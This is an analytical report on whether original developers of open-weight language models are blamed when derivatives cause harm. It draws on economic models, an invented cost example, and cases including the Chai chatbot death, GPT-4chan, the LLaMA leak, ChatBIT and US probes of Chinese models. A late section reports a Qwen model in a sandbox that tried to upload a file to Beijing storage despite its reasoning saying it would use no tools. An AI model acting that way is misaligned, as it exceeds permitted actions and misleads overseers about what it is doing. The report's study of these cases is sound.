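### Would better tracing help?

Better tracing seems the obvious remedy when people spread blame because they can't tell who is at fault. Food economists have considered this because unsafe food, like an unsafe model, can pass through several firms before it reaches anyone. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a chain of farms, marketing firms and consumers in which either the farms or the marketers can make the food unsafe. In the model, better traceability leads both groups to supply safer food because it raises their expected liability costs. Food becomes less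 safe as the number of farms and marketers grows.

Tracing would have the same effect on Northlake only if it reached Lull. Pouliot and Sumner's firms also face legal claims, whereas a company that can lose only its reputation depends on the public to draw the right conclusion from what the tracing shows.

*Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?* (Starbird and Amanor-Boadu, 2006) comes closest to the idea of a blame share. In its model, a supplier's costs depend on how accurate inspections are, how much a safety failure costs, and what proportion of that cost falls on the supplier. When suppliers can be made to pay for failures, they have a reason to deliver clean food only if inspections miss at least a certain amount of contaminated food. Presumably this is because perfect inspections would stop every bad batch before it hurt anyone, leaving suppliers no failures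 to pay for. An AI developer could become complacent in the same way if it expected app makers to catch everything.

Saak (2012), in *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation*, reaches the opposite conclusion about traceability. In his model, firms can see how hard their neighbours work, but customers can't. Sharing a reputation can raise profits because it lowers the cost of maintaining customers' trust, and mandatory traceability weakens the incentive to provide quality, even if the system costs nothing to run. This may be because firms that share a reputation have a reason to monitor each other. For example, if customers can trace bad fruit to a single farm, neighbouring farmers who sell under the same name no longer need to worry about it.

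Saak's mechanism works only if neighbours can see each other's work and act on what they see. Mara has never met most of the people who fine-tune Heron, and neither she nor Northlake can watch them work. Pouliot and Sumner's prediction therefore seems more likely to hold for derivatives. Saak's mechanism might apply to a small group of large developers whose engineers test each other's models and whose companies would all suffer from a ban on open weights.

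### A base model is an input to every derivative

Vineyards in a region and carmakers in a country are roughly equals, and each makes its own product. But Heron is part of every product in its family, so Northlake is more like the head office of a restaurant chain, which supplies all the outlets and can damage all of them at once.

Nocke and Strausz (2022) study this arrangement in *Collective Brand Reputation*. In their model, one "global" producer contributes to products in many markets, while a "local" producer contributes to only one. A product is good only if both make an effort. Customers see imperfect signs of quality, either separately for each product or combined under a single brand.

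Combining the signs tempts local producers to free-ride, because one bad outlet hardly affects the brand's average. But it gives customers better evidence about head office, whose effort affects every product. Suppose a derivative has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year if Northlake was careful and a 4% chance if it wasn't. The public would learn very little from one failure. But a thousand derivatives would produce about 20 failures if Northlake was careful and about 40 if it wasn't. If the failures were independent, chance would usually move these totals by only about five or six, so the public could tell whether Northlake had been careful.

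Nocke and Strausz show that if firms care enough about the future, a shared brand does better than separate ones, even when head office bears only a small part of the cost of effort. Their main results still hold if head office has to choose one level of effort for every market, as Northlake does when it trains Heron once for everybody.

This suggests that shared blame could give the original developer a stronger incentive than it gives fine-tuners. But in the theory, the chain must also give local producers a larger share of the revenue than of the costs, to offset their temptation to free-ride. Northlake usually has no revenue from derivatives to share. Mara can also undo Northlake's effort, while a lazy outlet in the theory only fails to add its own.

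The public must also connect the failures with head office. In 2014 an undercover report exposed poor hygiene at Burger King outlets in Cologne. According to Nocke and Strausz, the company tried to blame the outlets, but German consumers held it against the whole brand. By contrast, when airlines learned of problems at Boeing's assembly lines in Charleston, they refused aircraft assembled there. Burger King's customers could see the brand name, and airlines knew where their aircraft were assembled, but Lull's users have neither kind of information. Android, which phone makers modify and sell under their own brands, is a closer precedent than Burger King or Boeing.

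### When would a safeguard pay?

The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose Northlake is considering a safeguard designed to survive fine-tuning. On reputational grounds alone, it should invest if

L(p0 · a0 − p1 · a1) > c + d

L is the total reputational loss from a serious incident involving a derivative. The yearly chance of such an incident is p0 without the safeguard and p1 with it. Northlake's share of the blame is a0 without the safeguard and a1 with it. The safeguard costs c per year, and d is the value of the adoption Northlake loses if the safeguard leads some fine-tuners to choose a rival model.

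The left-hand side is the reputational loss Northlake can expect to avoid each year. In the table, L is $100 million, c + d is $2 million and p0 is 10%.

| Safeguard and blame | p1 | a0 | a1 | Loss avoided | Invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, full blame | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | $5m | Yes |
| Effective, small blame share | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | $1.5m | No |
| Weak, full blame | 0.095 | 1 | 1 | $0.5m | No |
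| Weak, but earns credit | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $3.1m | Yes |
| Useless, but earns credit | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $3m | Yes |
| Effective, but attracts blame | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −$0.5m | No |

In the first two rows, as in the simpler example at the start, the safeguard is worth its cost if Northlake takes all the blame, but not if it takes only a small share. The break-even share here is 40%.

In the third row, Northlake bears all the blame and still doesn't invest, because fine-tuners can remove the safeguard so easily that it barely reduces the risk. Making the public angrier at Northlake would not help much. Even if L doubled to $200 million, the safeguard would save Northlake only $1 million a year.

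The fourth row has the same weak safeguard and less blame overall, yet Northlake invests. People hold it half responsible if it did nothing and only a fifth responsible if it tried. The expression in brackets can be rewritten to separate the two benefits:

p0 · a0 − p1 · a1 = a0(p0 − p1) + p1(a0 − a1)

The first term on the right, $250,000, is the value of preventing incidents. The second, $2.85 million, is the value of being blamed less for the incidents that still happen. So blame gives Northlake a reason to act only if it depends on how much care Northlake takes. Heavy blame may achieve very little if it falls equally on careful and careless developers.

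But the public has to be able to tell when a developer has taken care. The safeguard in the fifth row prevents no harm, yet Northlake makes almost as much from it as from the one in the fourth. If journalists and customers can't tell a real safeguard from a good press release, Northlake has little reason to build a real one. Independent tests of how hard safeguards are to remove would make it harder to pass off an ineffective safeguard as a real one.

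A developer that advertises its safeguards might also attract more blame when they fail than one that promised nothing. In the last row, Northlake's share of the blame rises from 20% to 50% because it made a public commitment to safety. The safeguard halves the number of incidents, but Northlake's expected loss still rises, so it would reject the safeguard even if it were free.

The number of Heron derivatives also matters, because Northlake pays to develop the safeguard once but it could protect all of them. Suppose Heron became so popular that the expected number of incidents each year tripled, to 0.3 without the safeguard and 0.15 with it. If Northlake still received 30% of the blame, the safeguard would avoid $4.5 million of losses instead of $1.5 million, which is more than the original $2 million cost. A popular developer could therefore have good reason to invest even if it received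 only a small part of the blame for each incident. However, it would also have more fine-tuners to lose, and if d tripled along with the number of derivatives, the safeguard might still not be worth adding.

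## Who was blamed when models built on GPT-J caused harm?

In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported a death that involved a real chain like the invented one of Northlake, Heron and Lull. EleutherAI, a research group, had published a language model called GPT-J, and Chai Research, a small American company, had fine-tuned it for a companion app. Nine months earlier, a YouTuber had used GPT-J to make a model that wrote hate speech. The public could have blamed EleutherAI in both cases.

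EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and it released GPT-J the following year. Because OpenAI rented out access to GPT-3, it could ban anyone who misused the model, but EleutherAI had no such control over GPT-J. GPT-J was a raw text predictor with no safety training for Chai or the YouTuber to remove.

### The Chai case

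The newspaper La Libre called the man Pierre. He was in his thirties, had a wife and two young children, and had become very distressed about climate change. For the last six weeks of his life he talked to a chatbot called Eliza on the Chai app, and his widow later gave La Libre the conversations. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the chatbot told him that his wife and children were dead, and sent messages feigning love and jealousy. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* (2023) adds that he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet, and that it encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. The logs can't prove this, but they leave little doubt that the chatbot behaved dangerously.

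Chai had about 5 million users and did not market the app as a mental health service. People could talk to ready-made characters, such as a "possessive girlfriend", or write their own. Eliza was the default character, though users had also made several others named Eliza. The app ran on Chai's own language model, which the company had made by fine-tuning GPT-J several times and applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model to give more of the answers that people prefer. Other developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the result depends on which answers the trainer rewards.

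De Standaard, another Belgian newspaper, tested the app and found that the technology could encourage suicide, according to the AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Vice's reporters also tested it and got information about suicide methods with very little prompting. Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp told them that after hearing about the death, the company had worked around the clock to add a feature that shows a supportive message when a user raises an unsafe subject. When Vice tested the app again, it still gave harmful answers to explicit requests.

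Chai's other co-founder, Thomas Rialan, told Vice that "it wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for this tragic story," because Chai had done all the work of making the model more emotional, fun and engaging. Chai had an obvious motive to blame its supplier, so Rialan's statement is fairly good evidence that Eliza's personality came from Chai's work. But Chai also had a reason to present the model as its own achievement, and Beauchamp boasted to Vice about the size of the dataset they had trained it on.

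Rialan's defence also leaves out what EleutherAI might have done to prevent the harm. A version of GPT-J that avoided encouraging self-harm might have been harder to turn into Eliza, but probably no one in 2021 could have built one that still avoided it after so much fine-tuning.

### Whom people blamed for the death

Most accounts treated Chai as the maker. The Markup called it the company that developed Eliza and didn't mention EleutherAI. The AI Incident Database lists Chai as developer and deployer. Vice explained the connection with GPT-J but printed Rialan's defence alongside it. One article, *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband’s Suicide*, wrongly credits EleutherAI with creating the app's bots. A few people who followed AI closely did blame EleutherAI, and one online commenter wanted it to explain publicly whether the benefits of its work outweighed the harm.

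Some coverage named OpenAI or its product ChatGPT, though neither had anything to do with the app. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) correctly identifies GPT-J and EleutherAI in its text, but then mentions OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT can give harmful answers. La Libre wrote that Eliza used "ChatGPT technology". The OECD runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) names GPT-J in one paragraph and a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in the next.

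ChatGPT was four months old and already the world's best-known chatbot, so some writers may have used its name for similar chatbots. The headline therefore doesn't prove that readers thought worse of OpenAI. But anyone who read only the headline would have connected the death with OpenAI and learned nothing about Chai or EleutherAI.

Mathieu Michel, the Belgian minister responsible for digital policy, met the family and said it was essential to define responsibilities clearly. He added that content publishers must not use technology as an excuse to avoid responsibility, which most naturally refers to a company in Chai's position. But when he spoke about the technology's dangers, he named ChatGPT.

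### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories, and the resulting model, GPT-4chan, learned to imitate it. Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote about 30,000 messages in a few days, and *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that many readers took them for a person.

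He revealed the project in a video on 3 June 2022. According to The Gradient (2022), he also published the model on Hugging Face, set up a website where anyone could talk to it, and released the code for running it on a server, but not the code for the bots. He warned in the model card that the model was very likely to produce hate speech.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent and argued that only registered researchers should have access to the model. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, challenged him on the model's Hugging Face page, writing in *Decision to Post*, "Someone is responsible for that content, and I think that someone is you." Later that month Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signatories, who included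 staff at Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, said that Kilcher's actions deserved censure but did not mention GPT-J or EleutherAI.

Kilcher called the project a prank and challenged his critics to name a concrete harm from GPT-4chan that people couldn't also cause with GPT-J, which was already free to download. If he was right, one might have expected someone to question EleutherAI's release of GPT-J. The Gradient instead replied that GPT-4chan was worse because it was ready-made for hate speech, which saved an abuser the work of training it.

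Cramer came closest to asking whether EleutherAI was at fault. She pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that GPT-3 had guardrails against this kind of use, so Kilcher had to build on GPT-J. But she blamed him for taking advantage of the missing guardrails, rather than EleutherAI for leaving them out. She also called GPT-3's guardrails "deeply annoying", so she may not have wanted EleutherAI to copy them.

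OpenAI was again mentioned more often than its role justified. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate, told Vice that questions about how GPT-3 was constrained should go to GPT-3's developers, although Kilcher hadn't used GPT-3. In *Automated Trolling*, Vee (2022) asks who else might be responsible and suggests 4chan's users, the researchers who collected their posts, OpenAI and Hugging Face. She knows that Kilcher used GPT-J but doesn't name EleutherAI, though her mention of "all the other open systems" involved may include it. The AI Incident Database's *YouTuber Built, Made Publicly Available, and Released Model* attributes GPT-J to OpenAI. The model's name, which follows OpenAI's pattern, probably added to the confusion.

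Hugging Face received much more criticism than EleutherAI. One critic, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, called Hugging Face the "model custodian" and wanted it to carry out ethics reviews. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's page that the experiment on 4chan was "pretty bad and inappropriate". He initially kept the model available because it carried clear warnings and researchers could learn from it, but disabled the tool that let visitors try it in a browser. Users objected that more than a thousand people had already downloaded the weights. Hugging Face hurriedly added a way to restrict access, then blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

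Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, later said that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release and that it should probably have asked him to wait. Hugging Face could therefore have intervened beforehand, and critics could demand afterwards that it take down the model's page. EleutherAI had no such page and could not recall GPT-J, which may be one reason people did not criticize it.

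### What happened to Chai and EleutherAI

It is unclear how much business Chai lost. Two years later, in a letter on the U.S. Senate's website (2025), Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch asked Beauchamp what safety measures Chai had introduced, what data it used to train its models and how many people worked on safety. They treated the models as Chai's own and did not ask whose work it had built on. Chai may no longer have been using GPT-J by then, but the questions would have been just as relevant to a derivative of any other model.

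The senators were responding partly to the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used a rival companion app, Character.AI. Character.AI has faced far heavier consequences than Chai. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says several states began investigating the company after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general intervened in its bankruptcy to protect its users. Harm linked to one companion app had brought scrutiny to another, much as Volkswagen's scandal hurt BMW, but the senators' letter to Chai did not extend that scrutiny to the developer of a base model.

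EleutherAI seems to have kept its standing with researchers and legislators after both cases, which matters a great deal to a non-profit that depends on outside support. Four months after GPT-4chan, Phang, Bradley and colleagues wrote in *EleutherAI* (2022) that the group's work had been "received positively", but they were members of the group, so this is weak evidence. Stronger evidence came in late 2023, after the Chai case, when the US Senate invited EleutherAI's executive director, Biderman, to advise it on AI. Biderman argued for more funding for open research and warned against secrecy.

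Other people have since trained models on 4chan posts. The *GPT4chan Series Release*, also on Hugging Face, includes one model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and another on Mistral Small. Their maker left the Politically Incorrect board out of the training data, so they may be less extreme than Kilcher's model.

### How much the cases reveal about other developers

In both cases, Vice reported within days of the story breaking that GPT-J was the base model, so anyone who wanted to blame EleutherAI had the information to do so. Most people blamed whoever had fine-tuned the model and made it available to the public. This suggests that better records of which base model a system was built on would not, by themselves, make people hold original developers responsible.

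But these fine-tuners were unusually easy to blame. Kilcher announced what he had done in a video, and Chai modified the model, ran the app and publicly accepted responsibility for its personality. Lull's users would find it harder to know whom to blame, because Mara and the repackager are little known and Lull's maker could say it had only downloaded a file. Northlake might then be the most recognisable company in the chain.

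The two cases may underestimate how much blame a famous company would receive. EleutherAI sold no product, so it had no customers to lose, and most newspaper readers had never heard of it. If journalists and officials brought up ChatGPT in a case that didn't involve it, they would be even more likely to name Meta in a case that involved Llama.

Because GPT-J had no safety training, the cases can't show whether the public gives a developer credit for safeguards that somebody else removes. But they suggest that a developer could leave safeguards out without much damage to its reputation. In the earlier calculation, this means a0, the developer's share of the blame when it has no safeguard, was very small. If a0 were 5%, with the same invented loss of $100 million and a 10% yearly chance of an incident, the developer's expected loss would be $500,000 a year. Even a perfect safeguard could save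 no more than that, so one costing $2 million would never pay for itself on reputational grounds.

That share may be higher now. When EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021, few people expected a free language model to refuse anything. Many developers now give their open models safety training before release, so a company that released a powerful model without any would stand out, and people might be quicker to blame it if a derivative did harm.

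## When do politicians blame the original developer?

In 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-J for anyone to download, and no politician seems to have complained, even after the Chai death. Meta was more careful in February 2023, when it offered LLaMA, its first Llama language model, only to researchers who applied. But within four months, two US senators were holding Meta responsible for what other people might do with it.

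### The LLaMA leak

Meta considered applications for access to its language model LLaMA case by case, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research, according to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 3 March, a torrent of the model appeared on 4chan, Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. A torrent lets people download files from one another, so no central site can remove them. Users soon copied the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, and *Runaway LLaMA* says that Meta responded with takedown requests. Meta told VICE that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

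On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. They said Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread and appeared not to have assessed the risk properly. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators also complained that Meta had published much less about its testing than OpenAI had. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and that they stop a few companies from dominating AI.

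Some of the evidence in the senators' letter to Meta came from other people's use of LLaMA. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca, then taken Alpaca offline after it gave false and troubling answers. (The news article that the senators cite also mentions rising costs.) So politicians do sometimes hold a derivative's behaviour against the original developer, although almost nobody did this to EleutherAI.

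Two of the nine questions in the letter directly concern modified versions of LLaMA. The senators asked what Meta had done to track how people were distributing, repurposing and using the model, and what it had done during and after training to ensure that nobody could abuse it after release. Taken literally, the second question is about tamper resistance, though the senators may only have meant ordinary safety training. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA over the internet instead of releasing the weights, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish.

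The senators wanted answers by 15 June. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Meta does not seem to have published a written reply.

Several experts told VentureBeat that the senators had picked an odd target. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, and William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just released a better open model. Falcon wondered what the US government could do about that model. Congress can summon Zuckerberg and embarrass him publicly, but it can't do the same to an institute in Abu Dhabi.

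Meta also already had a bad reputation in Congress. The senators mentioned in their letter that the company was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. At a hearing that July, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Hawley named Google, Microsoft and Meta and said that AI had "all the same players" as social media, which Congress had failed to regulate.

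But fame and old grudges can't explain everything. LLaMA was more capable than earlier models that the public could download, and the Emirati model came out only after the leak. Manning noted that EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, less than a third of LLaMA's, but he didn't think Meta had taken an unacceptable risk.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter, and this time businesses could use it for free. The letter did not make Meta more careful about who got its weights, if that was what the senators had hoped.

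Meta did do more to show that it had taken care with Llama 2. It had people try to provoke the model into bad behaviour before release, and it published a guide to responsible use and an acceptable use policy, according to Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2, an AI language model*. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) that tests involving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" problems. These steps addressed some of the senators' complaints. The letter probably wasn't the main reason for them, because a model of that size takes months to prepare and ChatGPT had already led people to expect some safety training.

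None of this did much to control derivatives. Meta published Llama 2 as a conversational model and as a raw text predictor. Fine-tuners who disliked refusals could start from the raw version, which had no safety training, or remove the conversational version's safety training for less than $200, as Lermen and colleagues showed. Clegg told Axios that it was impossible to "predict or litigate for all downstream uses". His main defence was that Llama 2 was too weak to worry about, and "much, much dumber" than the artificial general intelligence that people feared.

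After the leak, Meta lost control of one model, had to do some legal work and received a critical letter. The leak led to no fine or new law. A week after Llama 2 came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, told Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee that the growth of open models was going down "a very dangerous path". According to Blumenthal's office, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that people who publish models that are easy to misuse should start thinking about whether they ought to be liable.

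Meta kept defending openness. In September 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that outsiders could find flaws in open models and that a common standard would speed up progress. He also argued that publishing current tools would let America improve its models faster than potential adversaries could obtain and build on them, but said that not every model could or should be open (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023).

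### ChatBIT

Nine months later, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model they had made from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions, according to Mobile World Live. Pomfret and Pang (2024) of Reuters brought the paper to wide attention on 1 November 2024.

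The paper is good evidence that people working for the Chinese military modified Llama, but much weaker evidence that they gained anything important by doing so. They fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. They could also have used a Chinese model, since Alibaba was already publishing Qwen.

Meta replied that the PLA was not authorised to use its models. Its terms did ban military use, as SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) notes. Meta also made the self-serving but probably true claim to Reuters that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

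News coverage still gave Meta a prominent role. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described the project in a headline as developed "on back of Meta's Llama", and GZERO Media wrote that Meta's openness had enabled the researchers to build ChatBIT. EleutherAI had received far less attention in the Chai case.

Safety training would not have protected Meta from this story. People objected to who was using Llama, and models are not generally trained to refuse to summarize intelligence reports. A safeguard would have left the chance of the incident unchanged, so by the earlier calculation its reputational value here would have been zero. Only keeping the weights private would have helped, and perhaps not even that, since the original LLaMA's weights had leaked.

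ChatBIT came up again in Congress in April 2025, at a Senate hearing chaired by Hawley. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI years earlier, and she linked those briefings directly to China's military use of Llama. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality." Her complaint was mostly about Meta's dealings with the Chinese government rather than Llama's safeguards.

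On 4 November 2024, the Monday after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, as an exception to its ban on military use. Meta had probably begun planning the change before the story appeared, since it announced partners that included Lockheed Martin and could hardly have signed them all up over a weekend. Whatever explains the timing, the change gave the US government a reason to want Llama to succeed.

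### Meta's releases up to 2026

Meta released Llama 4 the following April, with weights that people could still download and modify. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Some observers suspected a commercial motive, since Meta was spending heavily on AI and might not want to give the results away. They were guessing, and both safety and commercial concerns could have influenced Meta.

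The statement was also less of a change than it seemed. Clegg had written in July 2023 that safety sometimes requires a closed model, and LeCun told the Senate much the same two months later. In July 2026 Meta signed the open letter in favour of open weights, and that October a VentureBeat article listed the model Muse Spark Open with Llama among Meta's open releases. Meta seems to have become more selective about which models it releases openly, but neither the senators' letter nor ChatBIT looks like the turning point.

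Meta's explanations for publishing weights have been fairly consistent. Fortune (2023) reports that Clegg spoke against leaving AI in the hands of a few corporate giants and argued that companies had gained strategic advantages from open-source software in the past. An Axios journalist thought Meta was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The senators' letter also cites LeCun as having said that open models were key to Meta's commercial success. If so, a hostile letter every year or two would do Meta little harm compared with what it gains from publishing weights.

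### Chinese models in American products

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot face a different kind of political blame, because American politicians distrust them for being Chinese even when no one has pointed to a harmful derivative. In December 2025 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, joined colleagues in urging the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company. The listing would have restricted the Pentagon's ability to sign contracts with DeepSeek.

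The following February, American AI companies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill their models through more than 16 million exchanges. The chairmen began an investigation in April and sent their first two letters to American companies that had built products on Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, about Composer 2, which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a fact Anysphere had not at first disclosed. They asked for any assessment Anysphere had made of the legal, reputational or security risks of using a Chinese base model, and for its internal messages about whether and when to tell customers. They also asked for the results of any search for hidden backdoors and a description of every route a customer's code might take. They did not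 allege that any customer's code had reached China.

Airbnb received a letter because its customer service agent used Alibaba's Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting such models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", as quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

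Suspicion of a Chinese developer therefore carries over to Western products. It also seems to spread from one Chinese developer to another. Alibaba was not among the three companies accused in February, yet the letter to Airbnb cited a White House memo about distillation as a reason not to rely on Alibaba's Qwen. This resembles what happened to BMW after Volkswagen's scandal, but the comparison is imperfect because Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, one of the three accused companies.

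The chairmen's concerns had some basis. Chinese companies have to obey Chinese law, and US government tests found that leading Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions far more often than comparable American ones. Someone choosing a model for sensitive work could reasonably consider its origin. But an app maker that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to the original developer, so the danger is much smaller than with a service hosted in China.

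It is hard to tell how much the letters hurt anyone's business. Cursor later began training models from scratch, but a company of its size might have done so anyway. In August 2026, four months after the letters, Harvey proudly named Kimi K3 as the base for its legal model. In a letter they had just sent to the delivery company DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that American companies choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Suspicion may make companies hesitate, but some apparently still decide the savings are worth it.

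### Cohere's report on Qwen

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a report that seemed to undermine the argument for running Chinese models on one's own servers. Cohere had been testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox with no internet access, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting a certain kind of malicious download. According to the report, the model instead tried to upload a file to storage in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

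The details are less alarming. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the upload contained a fixed test string and none of the information the model had just gathered about its surroundings. Cohere saw this behaviour less than once in 100,000 calls, and when it repeated the prompt, the model wrote the rule correctly. In later tests the model tried suspicious addresses more often, but only after researchers had given it partial reasoning and commands that led towards them. The storage location did not exist when Franzen checked, though it might have existed earlier.

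Cohere acknowledged that the model might have learned the behavior from examples of network requests in its training data, without anyone intending it. Critics thought this likely, and several compared it to an American model trying to send a file to Amazon's cloud, which few people would find suspicious. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers and used the report to promote its own security practices. It did not publish the same test for Llama, DeepSeek or its own models, so its results don't show whether Qwen's behavior is unusual. It did release a record of the incident and a script so that others could try to reproduce it.

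Even a harmless habit could cause trouble if an agent with access to a company's files acted on it. If the habit is in the weights, derivatives may inherit it. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that people had downloaded this model more than three million times in two months, and that many quantized versions and coding derivatives were in circulation. The original developer would deserve most of the blame for such a flaw, because neither a fine-tuner nor a repackager would have put it there. It is also one of the few kinds of problem that Alibaba could fix for everyone who builds on its next model. Alibaba had not replied to reporters' questions by the day after the report.

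### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the US government had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Garbarino and Moolenaar wanted to go further, and their final report, published in November, made twelve recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

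In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A bill of materials would help show a model's origin. This would make harm easier to trace for a developer such as Northlake, but in this political climate it would probably first help customers avoid Chinese models, including those that had caused no harm.

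The foreword also says that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can strip the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's latest model, which US government testers identified as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. This is a serious concern, but it applies to American models too, and Llama 2's safeguards were much cheaper to remove. The report nevertheless recommends that the United States build its own open-weight models, whereas in 2023 senators asked Meta to justify publishing weights at all. These were different politicians in a different chamber, so no one has necessarily changed their mind, but many in Washington now seem to object more to where an open model comes from than to its being open.

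### Fame, nationality and reach

The table compares the cases in which politicians or the press drew attention to a base model.

| Case | Known harm | Main political target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and Chai, 2023 | A death | Chai, the fine-tuner and app maker |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Scattered minor misuse | Meta, the original developer |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | None shown | Meta, as part of a wider complaint about China |
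| Composer 2, 2026 | None shown | Anysphere for using Kimi, and Moonshot for distillation |
| Airbnb's use of Qwen, 2026 | None shown | Airbnb, for choosing a Chinese model |

In these cases, the pattern of political blame matches developers' fame and nationality better than the harm their models contributed to or the care they took. EleutherAI's models had contributed to the most harm, but EleutherAI did not receive the most criticism. Meta fared no better than EleutherAI in 2023, even though it had at least tried to limit who could have its model.

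The effect of wealth on blame is harder to separate from that of fame, because Meta has plenty of both and EleutherAI had little of either. Congress pursued Moonshot, a startup that few American voters could name, so a Chinese developer apparently doesn't have to be rich or famous to attract blame.

Five cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Politicians paid little attention to language models when GPT-J came out in 2021, but ChatGPT was widely known by June 2023. They may also prefer to target companies that can't easily ignore them. Garbarino and Moolenaar could demand documents from Anysphere and Airbnb, but Moonshot and Alibaba could have ignored a similar letter. This would explain why the companies that had to answer questions were American even when the accusation was mainly against Chinese ones.

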